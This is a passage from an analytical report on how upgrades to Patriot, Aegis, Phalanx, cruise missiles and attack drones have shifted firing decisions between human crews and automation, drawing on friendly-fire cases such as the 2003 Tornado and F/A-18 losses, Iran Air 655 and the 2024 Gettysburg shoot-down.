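The computer classified each track mainly by its flight profile and by whether the object answered an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, a coded radio question that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, noted in its review of the war that Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003. They could, however, fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. When the computer changed a track's label from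 aircraft to anti-radiation missile, it therefore also changed what the rules allowed the crew to do.

### Three incidents in 2003

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into a Patriot crew's shooting down of a British Tornado in the early hours of 23 March 2003. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, at just under 18,000 feet, its flight profile matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no answer. The crew then launched, killing both men in the Tornado.

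Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, puts it at under a minute and adds that the operators were newly trained and had up to 50 tracks to monitor. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, perhaps counting only the last stage of the decision. The difference matters because the British inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change, which would have been much more feasible with a minute than with ten seconds.

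It is also unclear what the crew decided. The Ministry of Defence says they launched the missile. Hawley implies that batteries were in automatic mode at this point in the war, in which case the crew may have decided not to stop the computer from launching it.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and attacked it, but nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* reports that the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, while Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* mentions only that a radar was bombed. The Defense Science Board counts this as a Patriot friendly-fire incident, although the Patriot did not fire. It does not describe what the Patriot crew saw or how long they had to react.

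By then some commanders wanted a second check before every shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the computer could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference caused the system to display an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they were close to each other and following the same aircraft.

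The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired a PAC-3 missile, which searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. Hawley gives no decision time for this case, but notes that there is often too little time to get permission from higher command before engaging a ballistic missile.

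An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the director, on the grounds that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight. The director formally had the power to stop the missile, but was relying on an improvised safeguard. The order that lifted this safeguard sounded like an instruction to prepare, but it triggered the launch.

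### Nine missiles and two aircraft

Despite these losses, the Patriot system had a good record against ballistic missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and no ballistic missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. According to the Arms Control Association, the new PAC-3 interceptors intercepted two of the nine.

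*Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) describes a report by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who was less impressed. She pointed out that the Patriots had faced missiles that were slower and easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991, and had not coped with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board agreed that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but thought they were somewhat demanding targets because they had a short range and had to be hit high up in case they carried chemicals.

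Hawley puts the rate of friendly fire at 18 per cent, or two aircraft in 11 engagements. *Machine Failing* includes the F-16 case and gets 25 per cent, or three out of 12. Hawley's figure is the better measure of mistaken Patriot shots, because the Patriot was the target in the F-16 case.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and the Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500. These rare mistakes still made up 18 per cent of the shots because there were only nine real missiles among all those flights. For friendly aircraft to make up one shot in a hundred, with the same nine missiles, the Patriots could have made only about one mistake per 450,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board likewise noted that, with some 60 Patriot units and so many flights, even failures of very low probability could lead to a shoot-down.

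Automatic firing was a poor default because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. It was up to commanders, not the computer, to change the setting to suit what was in the air.

### How much of this was due to accumulated automation?

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls: very poor performance by identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, weak information sharing between air defence systems, and largely automatic operation of Patriot by crews who were taught to trust its software. Only the last is clearly about automation. The board also warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The two shoot-downs differ enough to consider separately.

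| Possible cause | Tornado | F/A-18 | Connection with the upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification equipment | Aircraft gave no IFF reply, and the battery lacked one set of codes | Probably little, since the computer fired at a false track | None apparent |
| Classification | Criteria broad enough to fit a descending jet | Interference that looked like a ballistic missile | Upgrades did not fully fix known errors |
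| Automatic firing | Uncertain | Decisive | Missile defence made the mode routine |
| Training | Engage early and trust the system | Director misjudged the effect of an order | The job changed faster than the training |
| Deployment | Communications equipment still in transit | Patriot radars operating close together | None apparent |

Faulty identification best explains the loss of the Tornado. The British inquiry concluded that the battery would not have misclassified the aircraft or fired if the aircraft had replied to the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send the encrypted query but had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could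 contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. A British minister told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Hansard, 2004).

However, IFF was known to fail, and the operator had to catch the error when it did. The operator had a symbol on a screen, little information from outside, and training that discouraged doubt. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had. Better identification equipment would probably have saved this Tornado without helping the crew catch later mistakes.

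Automation played a larger part in the F/A-18 case. If the system had not been in automatic mode, the order to make the launchers ready would not have fired anything. The accident also depended on several additions from different years: a firing mode from the 1970s, a ballistic missile role from the 1980s, an interceptor with its own seeker, and a standby procedure about a week old. It would have been hard to foresee the accident by reviewing any one of them.

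Hawley makes the most direct case that human control eroded gradually. He writes that control of Patriot shifted "by degrees" from manual operation to supervision as designers added automation to cope with harder threats. His evidence is a review of the Army's human-factors assessments and test reports since the mid-1980s. Assessors examined displays, controls and symbols and gave users questionnaires, and they used much the same methods for later upgrades, even though the operators' job had become quite different. Earlier tests had already shown some of the problems of 2003, but assessors or developers dismissed them as training problems to fix later, and they mostly went unfixed.

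Other parts of Patriot's history fit the phrase "by degrees" less well. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley himself calls the automatic mode a discontinuity and dates the new era to 1991, when operators switched it on against a Scud. The two accounts are compatible, because the capability came all at once while reliance on it grew with each success against missiles. But the gradual change was then largely a growth in trust, which lists of upgrades don't record.

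Crews in the 1991 war used the same mode and shot down no friendly aircraft, which is also evidence that automation alone is not enough to cause such mistakes. They may have been lucky, since the mistakes were rare even in 2003. Hawley attributes the difference to crews being less experienced and less trained by 2003. The Army's board of inquiry criticised their training as rote drills and judged Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

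*Machine Failing* blames the way the Army bought the software. It says the Army and the contractor, Raytheon, followed the waterfall method, so operators saw the product only when it was too late to change the basic design, and that more frequent versions with more feedback would have been safer. This is a serious objection to the view that incremental development is itself dangerous, and Hawley agrees with much of it. Patriot seems to have been upgraded in increments, but without the feedback that Boehm's spiral model was supposed to provide. Operational tests had shown years before the war that the computer could misclassify tracks, and later versions did not fully correct the problem.

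Hawley is an unusually well-placed witness, but he has a stake in the argument because a 1992 paper of his warned the Army against relying on automatic mode. The paper's date means the warning was not made in hindsight. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), an updated version of that paper, remains fairly positive about automation and concludes that air defence had become too demanding to run without it.

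On balance, accumulated automation explains why the crews were poor at catching errors, and it explains much of the loss of the F/A-18. It does not explain why the Tornado failed to identify itself or why the crew that shot it down was so isolated. Nobody has enough data to quantify how much each factor contributed.

### What changed after 2003

The quickest remedy was to forbid Patriot batteries to fire, even in self-defence, without specific permission from the Air Force, which controls Patriot operations. The Air Force imposed this rule after the F/A-18 was lost. Patriots did not fire again in that campaign, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. These restrictions put a person back into the decision, but that person is in another headquarters, and there may be no time to ask permission when a ballistic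 missile is approaching.

An upgrade also restored some human control. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), another article by Hawley, describes a function called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement. It has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, without the drawbacks of that improvised method. This returns firing from level 3 to level 2 in the profile.

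An operator's consent is a meaningful check only if the operator understands the track, and that understanding improved more slowly. Post-Deployment Build 6, a software version, was supposed to correct many of the faults found in 2003. Its operational test, which ended in 2006, also tried out a new coordination centre at battalion level, because the Army had concluded that two people in a van could no longer run engagements by themselves. Hawley writes that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The Army's evaluators found that operating the new version required more than the training standard provided. The request to release it nevertheless mostly ignored these problems.

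Part of the reason was administrative. If a test finds a fault in the equipment, the programme manager has to produce a plan for fixing it, and an evaluator tracks the plan's progress. The evaluator judged that it had no authority to require such a plan from the commands responsible for training. An upgrade could therefore pass even though no one had scheduled fixes for its training faults.

Hawley's team then tried a different kind of training, with experienced instructors and deliberate practice on hard cases. The trial went well, and units could then buy extra training equipment, but the Army did little to change how it taught. Armed Forces Journal quotes the Pentagon's testing director as saying that Patriot's growing complexity required more expertise than Army training provided. Routine transfers also moved people to other posts before they became good at the job.

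By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions, and used cases like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the computer's labels. But it had not substantially lengthened the training, and Hawley reported that similar incidents still happened in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode.

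Upgrades have continued. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, records a test of Build 7 from May 2012 to January 2013. Defense Industry Daily's *Timely Defenders* lists interceptors adapted separately for use against ballistic and cruise missiles, and a proposed rotating radar that would cover all directions instead of 120 degrees. Such a radar could warn crews earlier of an attack from the side or rear, but it could also give them more tracks to sort out.

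Combat use of Patriot has grown much faster than the public evidence about its crews. The Washington Times (2026) reported in September that the war in Ukraine and the defence against Houthi attacks and Iranian missile strikes had used up interceptors far faster than industry could replace them, but the report did not cover which modes crews use. Heavier use could increase or reduce human control. Scarce missiles give commanders a reason to insist on approving each shot, while large raids push them towards automatic firing. Even Hawley accepts automatic firing when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because operators who insist on checking every track may be overwhelmed.

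## How did ship defences come to fire on their own?

A warship may have less than a minute to stop a sea-skimming missile, and the US Navy built automatic firing into two of its defences, Aegis and Phalanx, from the start. Aegis is a combat system that connects a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) says it was first used in 1983 and is at the core of more than 80 American warships. Phalanx, a slightly older system, is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar that fires at whatever gets past the missiles. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* now lists it as a component of Aegis. As with Patriot, later upgrades mostly changed the targets and the data, but the Navy has been much stricter than the Army was about who may switch on the automatic mode.

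### Four settings and a key

Aegis has four settings for firing missiles at a track, the Navy's word for an object its radar is following. In the manual setting, operators work through every step. In Semi-Auto, the computer prepares part of the firing solution (the calculation of how to hit the target), and in Auto SM it prepares more, but in both settings a person must still act before a missile launches. In Auto-Special, the computer fires at any track that meets certain conditions unless someone stops it. On the control profile, firing is at level 3 in Auto-Special and at level 2 or lower in the other settings.

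The crew writes these conditions in advance, as rules that the Navy calls doctrine statements. According to *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training manual, they "define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions". *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) lists what a rule can test: a track's position, altitude, course and speed, how close it will pass, its assigned identity, its answer to identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. To give an invented example, one rule could have the system fire automatically at anything in the air that is below 300 metres, faster than 200 metres per second, heading for the ship and not answering IFF queries, while another requires a person's approval for shots at aircraft. Two ships with identical software can therefore give their operators very different amounts of control.

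Captains rarely let Aegis do everything it can. Officers and senior sailors start drafting its rules months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. When the ship reaches its patrol area, the crew switches the rules on with the weapons disabled, to see whether ordinary local traffic would trigger them. The Fire Inhibit Switch, a key that cuts the current to the launchers, disables the weapons. Only the captain, or a watch officer authorised in the captain's written orders, may activate the rules. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable spending months in the Gulf with no rules active, as long as they were tested and ready.

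Galluch's sailors demonstrated the settings for Scharre in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special the computer fired within a few seconds, but only after the key had been turned by the tactical action officer, who turned it back right after the launch. On the last run they also destroyed the missile in flight. They faced one target at a time, so the demonstration is better evidence of the Navy's intended procedure than of how a tired crew would handle ten. Montgomery, a Navy commander, likewise reports that the Navy normally requires a human action before firing, although the system can work without one.

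### New versions, new tracks

The first Aegis ships guarded mainly against aircraft and cruise missiles. In the 2000s the Navy began adapting some of them to intercept ballistic missiles, and Baseline 9, a software version from the 2010s, lets one ship do both jobs at once. Adding ballistic missile defence probably mattered less for human control on Aegis than on Patriot, because Aegis ships intercept many ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, where there are no friendly aircraft to hit by mistake.

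A network called Cooperative Engagement Capability merges radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into a single track, so a ship can fire at something its own radar has not detected. In 2015, according to DOT&E, the Navy went further and fielded the first increment of a system that uses other units' sensors to hit targets beyond the ship's horizon. Sharing tracks gives the crew more warning time but makes it depend on equipment and people elsewhere, and an error in matching the shared data can give every ship the same wrong picture.

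Through all this, the crew gained time and lost some of its ability to check what it was shooting at. As far as is publicly known, the four firing settings stayed the same, so someone who compared only the settings of 1983 with those of today would miss this change in human control.

### A gun that needed no one to aim it

Phalanx automated nearly the whole engagement sequence in its first version. The US Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes a gun that detects, evaluates, tracks and engages missiles and fast aircraft on its own, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. The original model, Block 0, went to sea around 1980 with a search radar that could not cover high elevations. Seaforces Online's *Mk-15 CIWS* dates Block 1 to 1988 and Block 1B to 1999. Block 1A came between them, with a new computer that, according to the Federation of American Scientists, handled manoeuvring targets better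 and coordinated several weapons. NavWeaps traces the land-based version to a request in 2004.

| Version | Targets it added | Main technical change | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 0 | Anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft | Radar, computer and gun in one mount | The computer, once the crew enables automatic mode |
| Block 1 | Supersonic missiles and steeper attacks | Better search radar, faster firing | As before |
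| Block 1A | Missiles that manoeuvre | New computer, coordination of several weapons | As before |
| Block 1B | Small boats, helicopters, slow aircraft and drones | Infrared camera and video tracker | An operator, for boats and slow aircraft |
| Land-based | Rockets, artillery and mortar shells | Links to other radars | Automated sequence, reportedly with a last human check for friendly aircraft |

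Block 1B is the most interesting of these for human control because it added new types of target and also put a person back into the firing sequence. A missile coming at a ship at 300 metres per second is almost certainly hostile, and the crew has no time to discuss it. A small boat may belong to a fisherman, but it moves slowly enough for an operator to check it on camera before firing. Lowering the automatic mode's minimum target speed would have covered many of the aircraft that Block 1B added, but without that check.

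Identifying targets is easier in one respect for the land-based gun, because the mortar shells it shoots down carry no civilians. But it could hit a friendly helicopter in the line of fire, and shells that miss would come down on land instead of in the sea. The Army's version therefore fires shells that self-destruct if they miss.

An upgrade's price is a poor guide to its effect on targets. According to *Navy Overhauls Phalanx Ship Defense Weapon* (2013), converting an older gun to Block 1B cost about $4.5 million, while a kit for the next step, Baseline 2, cost $931,000. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*, the kit mostly replaced hard-to-get analogue parts but also included new software for engaging targets on or near the water. A reviewer who looked only at large purchases could easily miss this upgrade.

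### Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. This was one of the first times an Aegis ship had fought, and people made the decision to fire. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes a chaotic few minutes. The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes, while Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats with one of its gun mounts out of action. At one point the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that it heeled over. The captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire on an aircraft that was closing at five or six miles a minute.

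The crew made two important errors. First, the sailor who queried the airliner's transponder left the equipment set to the distance of the airport, which military aircraft also used. The equipment may have picked up another aircraft's military code, and the sailor reported an Iranian F-14 fighter. Second, when the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, a sailor reported that it was descending, and three others believed the same. Until then the captain had received correct altitudes. The captain ordered the missiles fired 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. When they left the ship, the airliner was nine miles away, above 13,000 feet and still climbing.

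The data Aegis collected was accurate. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nevertheless wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that the captain had no other prudent course, and that neither error was likely to have been decisive. He reasoned that an attacker could have used any transponder code or none, and could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. This is a fair point about the captain's dilemma, but Crowe had a stake in how the incident was explained. As the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* shows, he had first told the public that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its usual air corridor, and the investigation contradicted all three statements.

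Several writers think more automation would have helped. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, blames overloaded commanders and suggests that better automatic processing of the data might have prevented the shoot-down. Scharre adds that a system following well-written doctrine statements should not have fired at an aircraft on a commercial route with a working transponder.

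That depends on the rule's conditions. One possible condition is the track's identity, and the crew had already labelled this track an F-14. Under a rule to fire at any approaching hostile aircraft, the system would have acted on the crew's mistake sooner than they did. Under a rule that required the aircraft to be descending, with the altitude taken straight from the radar, it would not have fired. The crew misread or overlooked correct numbers. Kahn and colleagues say that the crew rejected a correct identification by the system, but this is doubtful because Crowe stressed that Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft.

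A much smaller change might have been enough. Crowe proposed that the large display show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so that nobody had to work it out from successive altitudes. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for the operators. A display upgrade like this automates some of the analysis but gives the person making the decision more information.

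### Phalanx misfires and the Red Sea

The known accidents with Phalanx happened when a friendly ship or aircraft was close to the target. In a 1989 exercise, the gun on USS El Paso destroyed a target drone, then fired at the falling wreckage and hit the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer. In February 1991, USS Missouri released chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar, as an Iraqi missile approached. The Phalanx on USS Jarrett, two or three miles away and in automatic mode, fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit Missouri but injured no one. In 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a target for it. Both crew members survived.

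Requiring a person to approve each burst would probably have prevented the Jarrett case, since the crew could have recognised a cloud of chaff beside a battleship. Approval would have helped less on Yūgiri, where, by the American account, an officer ordered the gun to fire before the A-6 had left the danger zone. In the El Paso case, restricting the gun's firing directions beforehand would have helped more than a supervisor with a second or so to react.

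The crew of USS Gravely needed automatic speed in January 2024, when the ship used its Phalanx against a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in five to six seconds, so requiring a separate human decision for the shot could have left the ship badly damaged.

Other engagements in the Red Sea went wrong without any sign that automatic firing was to blame. According to Ubiratã Online, a German warship mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone in February 2024, and the drone survived only because the ship's radar malfunctioned. Too little is public about the decision to fire to tell whether more or less automation would have helped the crew.

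### Gettysburg

Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet and fell into the sea.

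The Navy published its investigation a year later. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists many causes. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing on and off, but the sailors on duty did not know it was not working. Link 16, a radio network through which units share positions, had also been dropping out. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead also had problems. Sailors missed or ignored calls to cease fire. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet", but Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that commanders saw the danger too late for the word to help.

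Gettysburg was responsible for the whole group's air defence, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the other ships and had taken no part in planning that night's strike. The investigators held its captain responsible. They found that the captain had lost track of the situation, that the captain's team could not help correct this, and that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain.

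A person decided to fire, so the case does not support treating human approval as a sufficient safeguard. It also offers little support for Auto-Special. A rule that treated silence in reply to an IFF query as a sign of hostility would have relied on the same faulty equipment. A minimum speed might have protected the jets, because landing aircraft fly much slower than most cruise missiles. But the Houthis were also sending drones that night, and a captain who wanted the rule to cover them would have had to set the minimum so low that it also covered landing aircraft.

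Simpler automation would have been more useful. With a clear alarm that IFF had stopped working, the captain would have known how little the two tracks' lack of response meant. Better communication between the ships might have achieved the same without new technology.

The upgrades played some part in this. In one fault, identification friend or foe (IFF) replies did not match the tracks from Cooperative Engagement Capability, the network meant to improve everyone's picture of the sky. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has introduced 15 training initiatives. There is no public record of which software version introduced the IFF fault, so it would be premature to blame any particular upgrade. But the crew's picture of the sky had come to depend on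 more and more connections, while its formal authority had stayed the same.

### Can a captain decide in advance?

The Navy responds to concerns about automatic firing by arguing that doctrine statements are a form of human control. Galluch told Scharre that the aim is always "a conscious decision to fire a weapon", even when the captain makes that decision before the target appears. Scharre contrasts this with Patriot in 2003, when operators chose among a few modes that engineers had programmed years earlier. On an Aegis ship, the person responsible for the weapon, who usually has many years of experience at sea, approves the rules and can change them when the ship moves to another region.

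Deciding in advance gives officers weeks to argue about a rule, test it against real traffic and ask a more experienced colleague, none of which they can do in 30 seconds. They can also prepare for the large salvos that can overwhelm human operators, as Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy* notes. In a fictional scenario, Montgomery describes a destroyer that sinks because its captain had kept the automatic mode off. Requiring a person to approve every shot means accepting some risk of such a loss.

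Work draws a general principle from the Navy's practice. In his view, a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack meets the US standard of appropriate human judgment, even if the weapon then selects the target. He also requires whoever authorises the weapon to know enough about its performance, the intended target and the surroundings, including any civilians.

The main objection to this condition is that people would have to foresee too much. A rule written three months earlier cannot give them the understanding of the particular situation that Bode and Watts require. Scharre concedes that testing the rules with the weapons disabled only shows how the rules work in peacetime. The Vincennes was in a gun battle when it encountered an airliner from an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft, and no ordinary patrol would have prepared its crew to deal with both at once.

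Rules can also interact. Suppose one rule labels any aircraft that fails to answer an IFF query as hostile, and another fires at hostile aircraft that are low and approaching. Each may be reasonable on its own, but together they will shoot down a friendly helicopter that approaches at low altitude with a broken transponder. A set of 20 rules contains 190 pairs that might interact in this way. Galluch's crews do test for overlaps, but combat systems operators whom Montgomery interviewed distrusted the automatic mode, partly because they did not understand how the rules interact. If this lack of understanding is common, some captains are approving rules without knowing their combined effect.

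Scharre's earlier *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) gives a more general reason for doubt, based on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". The theory holds that when a system is complex and its parts react quickly to one another, some failures will come from combinations that nobody predicted. Scharre also notes that copies of the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas people make different ones. The IFF fault shows that shared mistakes are also a risk with a person in the loop, because crews on many ships were relying on the same flawed information.

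The Navy's argument is strongest for a narrow rule applied in an empty stretch of sea, and weaker near an aircraft carrier whose own jets are returning. Aegis also owed much of its good record to constant practice. Scharre wrote in 2018 that nothing like the Vincennes incident had happened for nearly thirty years, and Hawley, the Patriot psychologist, told him that Aegis crews learn from using their system every day. Gettysburg had far less practice with its group, only seven days.

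Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that once a military has fielded a system, the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed. Aegis is a partial exception, since crews write new rules for each deployment and the Navy could repair the IFF software after the shoot-down. But a crew cannot change how the software forms a track or matches an IFF reply to it. If an update changes either process, a rule the crew has already tested may cover different objects, even though its wording is the same.

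## Have upgrades to missiles and attack drones reduced control or returned it?

Some upgrades to missiles and attack drones have reduced human control, and others have returned it. A ship's crew under attack may have seconds to decide, but people who fire a cruise missile or launch a drone usually choose the moment themselves, and the weapon may then fly for minutes or hours. Their control during the flight depends largely on whether anyone can still see what the weapon is approaching, change its target or call it off. Some upgrades have added a data link that lets operators do this. Others let the weapon work without one, often because enemies jam radio links with noise.

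| Weapon | Who selects the target | Last chance to abort | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship Tomahawk, 1980s | The crew chooses an area, the missile a ship in it | Launch | Search by radar |
| Tomahawk Block IV, 2004 | People, who can switch targets in flight | Shortly before impact, if the link works | Two-way satellite link |
| Tomahawk Block V, maritime version | People choose a ship, the missile finds it | As for Block IV | Seeker for moving ships |
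| LRASM | People choose a ship, the missile picks it out from others | Not public | More sensors, a data link and route-planning software |
| Harpy | The munition, among radars of set types | Launch | Search for radars without an operator |
| Harop | An operator watching video | During the dive, if the link works | Camera and two-way link |

### Tomahawk: from searching to taking new orders

The first version of the Tomahawk cruise missile had more autonomy than most later ones. According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, the anti-ship version entered service first. A crew fired it in the general direction of an enemy ship. Some distance before the ship's expected position, the missile began to weave across the sea, searching for radar emissions and scanning with its own radar. It then locked on to a ship it detected. The crew could not call it back or see what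 it had found.

The missile's long range made this risky. At about 880 kilometres per hour, it took 31 minutes to reach a ship 460 kilometres away. A warship moving at 30 knots covers 29 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,650 square kilometres, which might also contain merchant ships. The US Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s without having used it in combat. The Soviet fleet was no longer a threat by then, and crews could rarely have known enough about the shipping around a distant target to fire with confidence. Autonomy in this family of weapons therefore fell for a while through the withdrawal of a weapon rather than an upgrade.

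The Block IV Tomahawk, which entered service in 2004, is the clearest case of an upgrade that returned control. When an earlier land-attack Tomahawk was fired at a building 1,000 kilometres away, nobody could control it during its flight of nearly 70 minutes. *Tomahawk (missile family)* describes how operators can send a Block IV missile to a preprogrammed alternative or a new target, or have it circle while they wait for a more important one. They can therefore stop an attack much later than before.

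Because of the link, operators also had to decide quickly which missile to redirect, which they had not had to do before. Cummings and Guerlain's students made more mistakes at this task when the computer's recommendation was wrong.

Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk's Chops* points out that an enemy can cut the link and that its transmissions can give the missile away. A short-range link might help, but would move control of the missile further down the chain of command. The article concludes that the Tomahawk must be able to find moving targets by itself. Block V, which the Navy began to receive in 2021, has a maritime version with a seeker for this purpose.

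The Tomahawk can therefore search for ships again, this time with a link. If someone sends the ship's latest position five minutes before the missile arrives, the ship can be anywhere in a circle of about 67 square kilometres, a fortieth of the old area. But the new missile also flies further, and after a shot from 1,600 kilometres with no updates, the circle would cover about 32,000 square kilometres, 12 times the old area. Whether people have more control over the new missile than over the 1980s version depends on whether the link works. The Navy has not said publicly what the missile does if the link fails and the missile finds several ships.

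### LRASM: one ship among three

Lockheed Martin adapted the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) from the JASSM-ER, an American cruise missile that attacks fixed targets on land. The company added a data link, a sensor that detects ships' radars, and software that steers the missile around air defences discovered on the way and picks out the intended ship from others nearby. American bombers have carried it since 2018 and Navy fighters since 2019.

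The dispute over how to classify LRASM began with a 2013 test off California. The New York Times reported the following year that the aircrew directed the missile at first, but contact ended about halfway through the flight and the missile then decided which of three ships to hit. The Pentagon called LRASM semi-autonomous because people choose its target before launch, and Scharre takes the same view in *Army of None*. The disagreement is over whether picking out a preselected ship counts as selecting a target.

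Whether a person or the missile selects the target depends on the launching crew's instructions. If the crew has identified a particular cruiser, a person has selected the target and the software only has to recognise it. But if several ships could fit the description they supply, the software chooses among them and so determines which ship's crew is attacked. The US directive classifies a missile sent to attack a particular ship differently from one sent to attack a class of ships. Public descriptions of LRASM don't make clear how specific its instructions have to be.

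The upgrade changes the missile's use more than a list of its functions suggests. The original missile already compared its infrared seeker's image with a stored picture of the target. This is fairly safe for a bridge, which doesn't move and has few lookalikes nearby. Much more depends on this kind of comparison when the target is a ship, because it can sail away and other ships can take its place.

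### Harpy and Harop: the operator comes back

Israel's Harpy has never had an operator to approve its attacks, so Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the US definition. It searches an area set before launch and dives on a radar that matches its list. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, dates the first loitering munitions, including the Harpy, to the 1980s.

Its successor, the Harop, unveiled in the late 2000s, has a camera and a two-way link. An operator watches the video, chooses what to attack and can call off the dive, after which the munition resumes circling. The operator probably returned because the range of targets grew. A munition can find a radar by its signal, but trucks and buildings emit no such signal, so a person has to identify them from the video. An operator returned to Phalanx for much the same reason when Block 1B began to engage small boats.

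A later Harpy uses the Harop's airframe but still attacks radars by itself. Customers can therefore buy two closely related aircraft, one with an operator choosing the target and one without. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that technical progress steadily reduces human control. It also means that a weapon's generation number is a poor guide to how much control its users have.

Watts, who has catalogued the automated functions of many such weapons, warns that outsiders generally cannot verify the operator's part in authorising a strike. The American Switchblade 300, for example, has a "wave-off" function that lets its operator cancel an attack if a civilian appears, but its manufacturer's officials have said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

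### Small drones that finish the attack

In Ukraine, the usual small attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by live video. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the situation in late 2024, drawing on interviews with soldiers, officials and companies. It reports success rates of only 10 to 15 per cent for most FPV missions and 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. Jammers cut the radio link, hills block it, and the video can lag by two or three seconds. A terminal guidance module, an inexpensive add-on computer, takes over the last part of the flight.

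Ukrainian units did not get all this automation at once, and many still fly drones from the first two rows of the table.

| Step | Who selects the target | Last chance to abort | Effect of jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised flight | Pilot | Impact | No attack unless the link returns |
| Lock-on | Pilot, by marking it on the video | Lock-on, or later if the link works | The attack continues |
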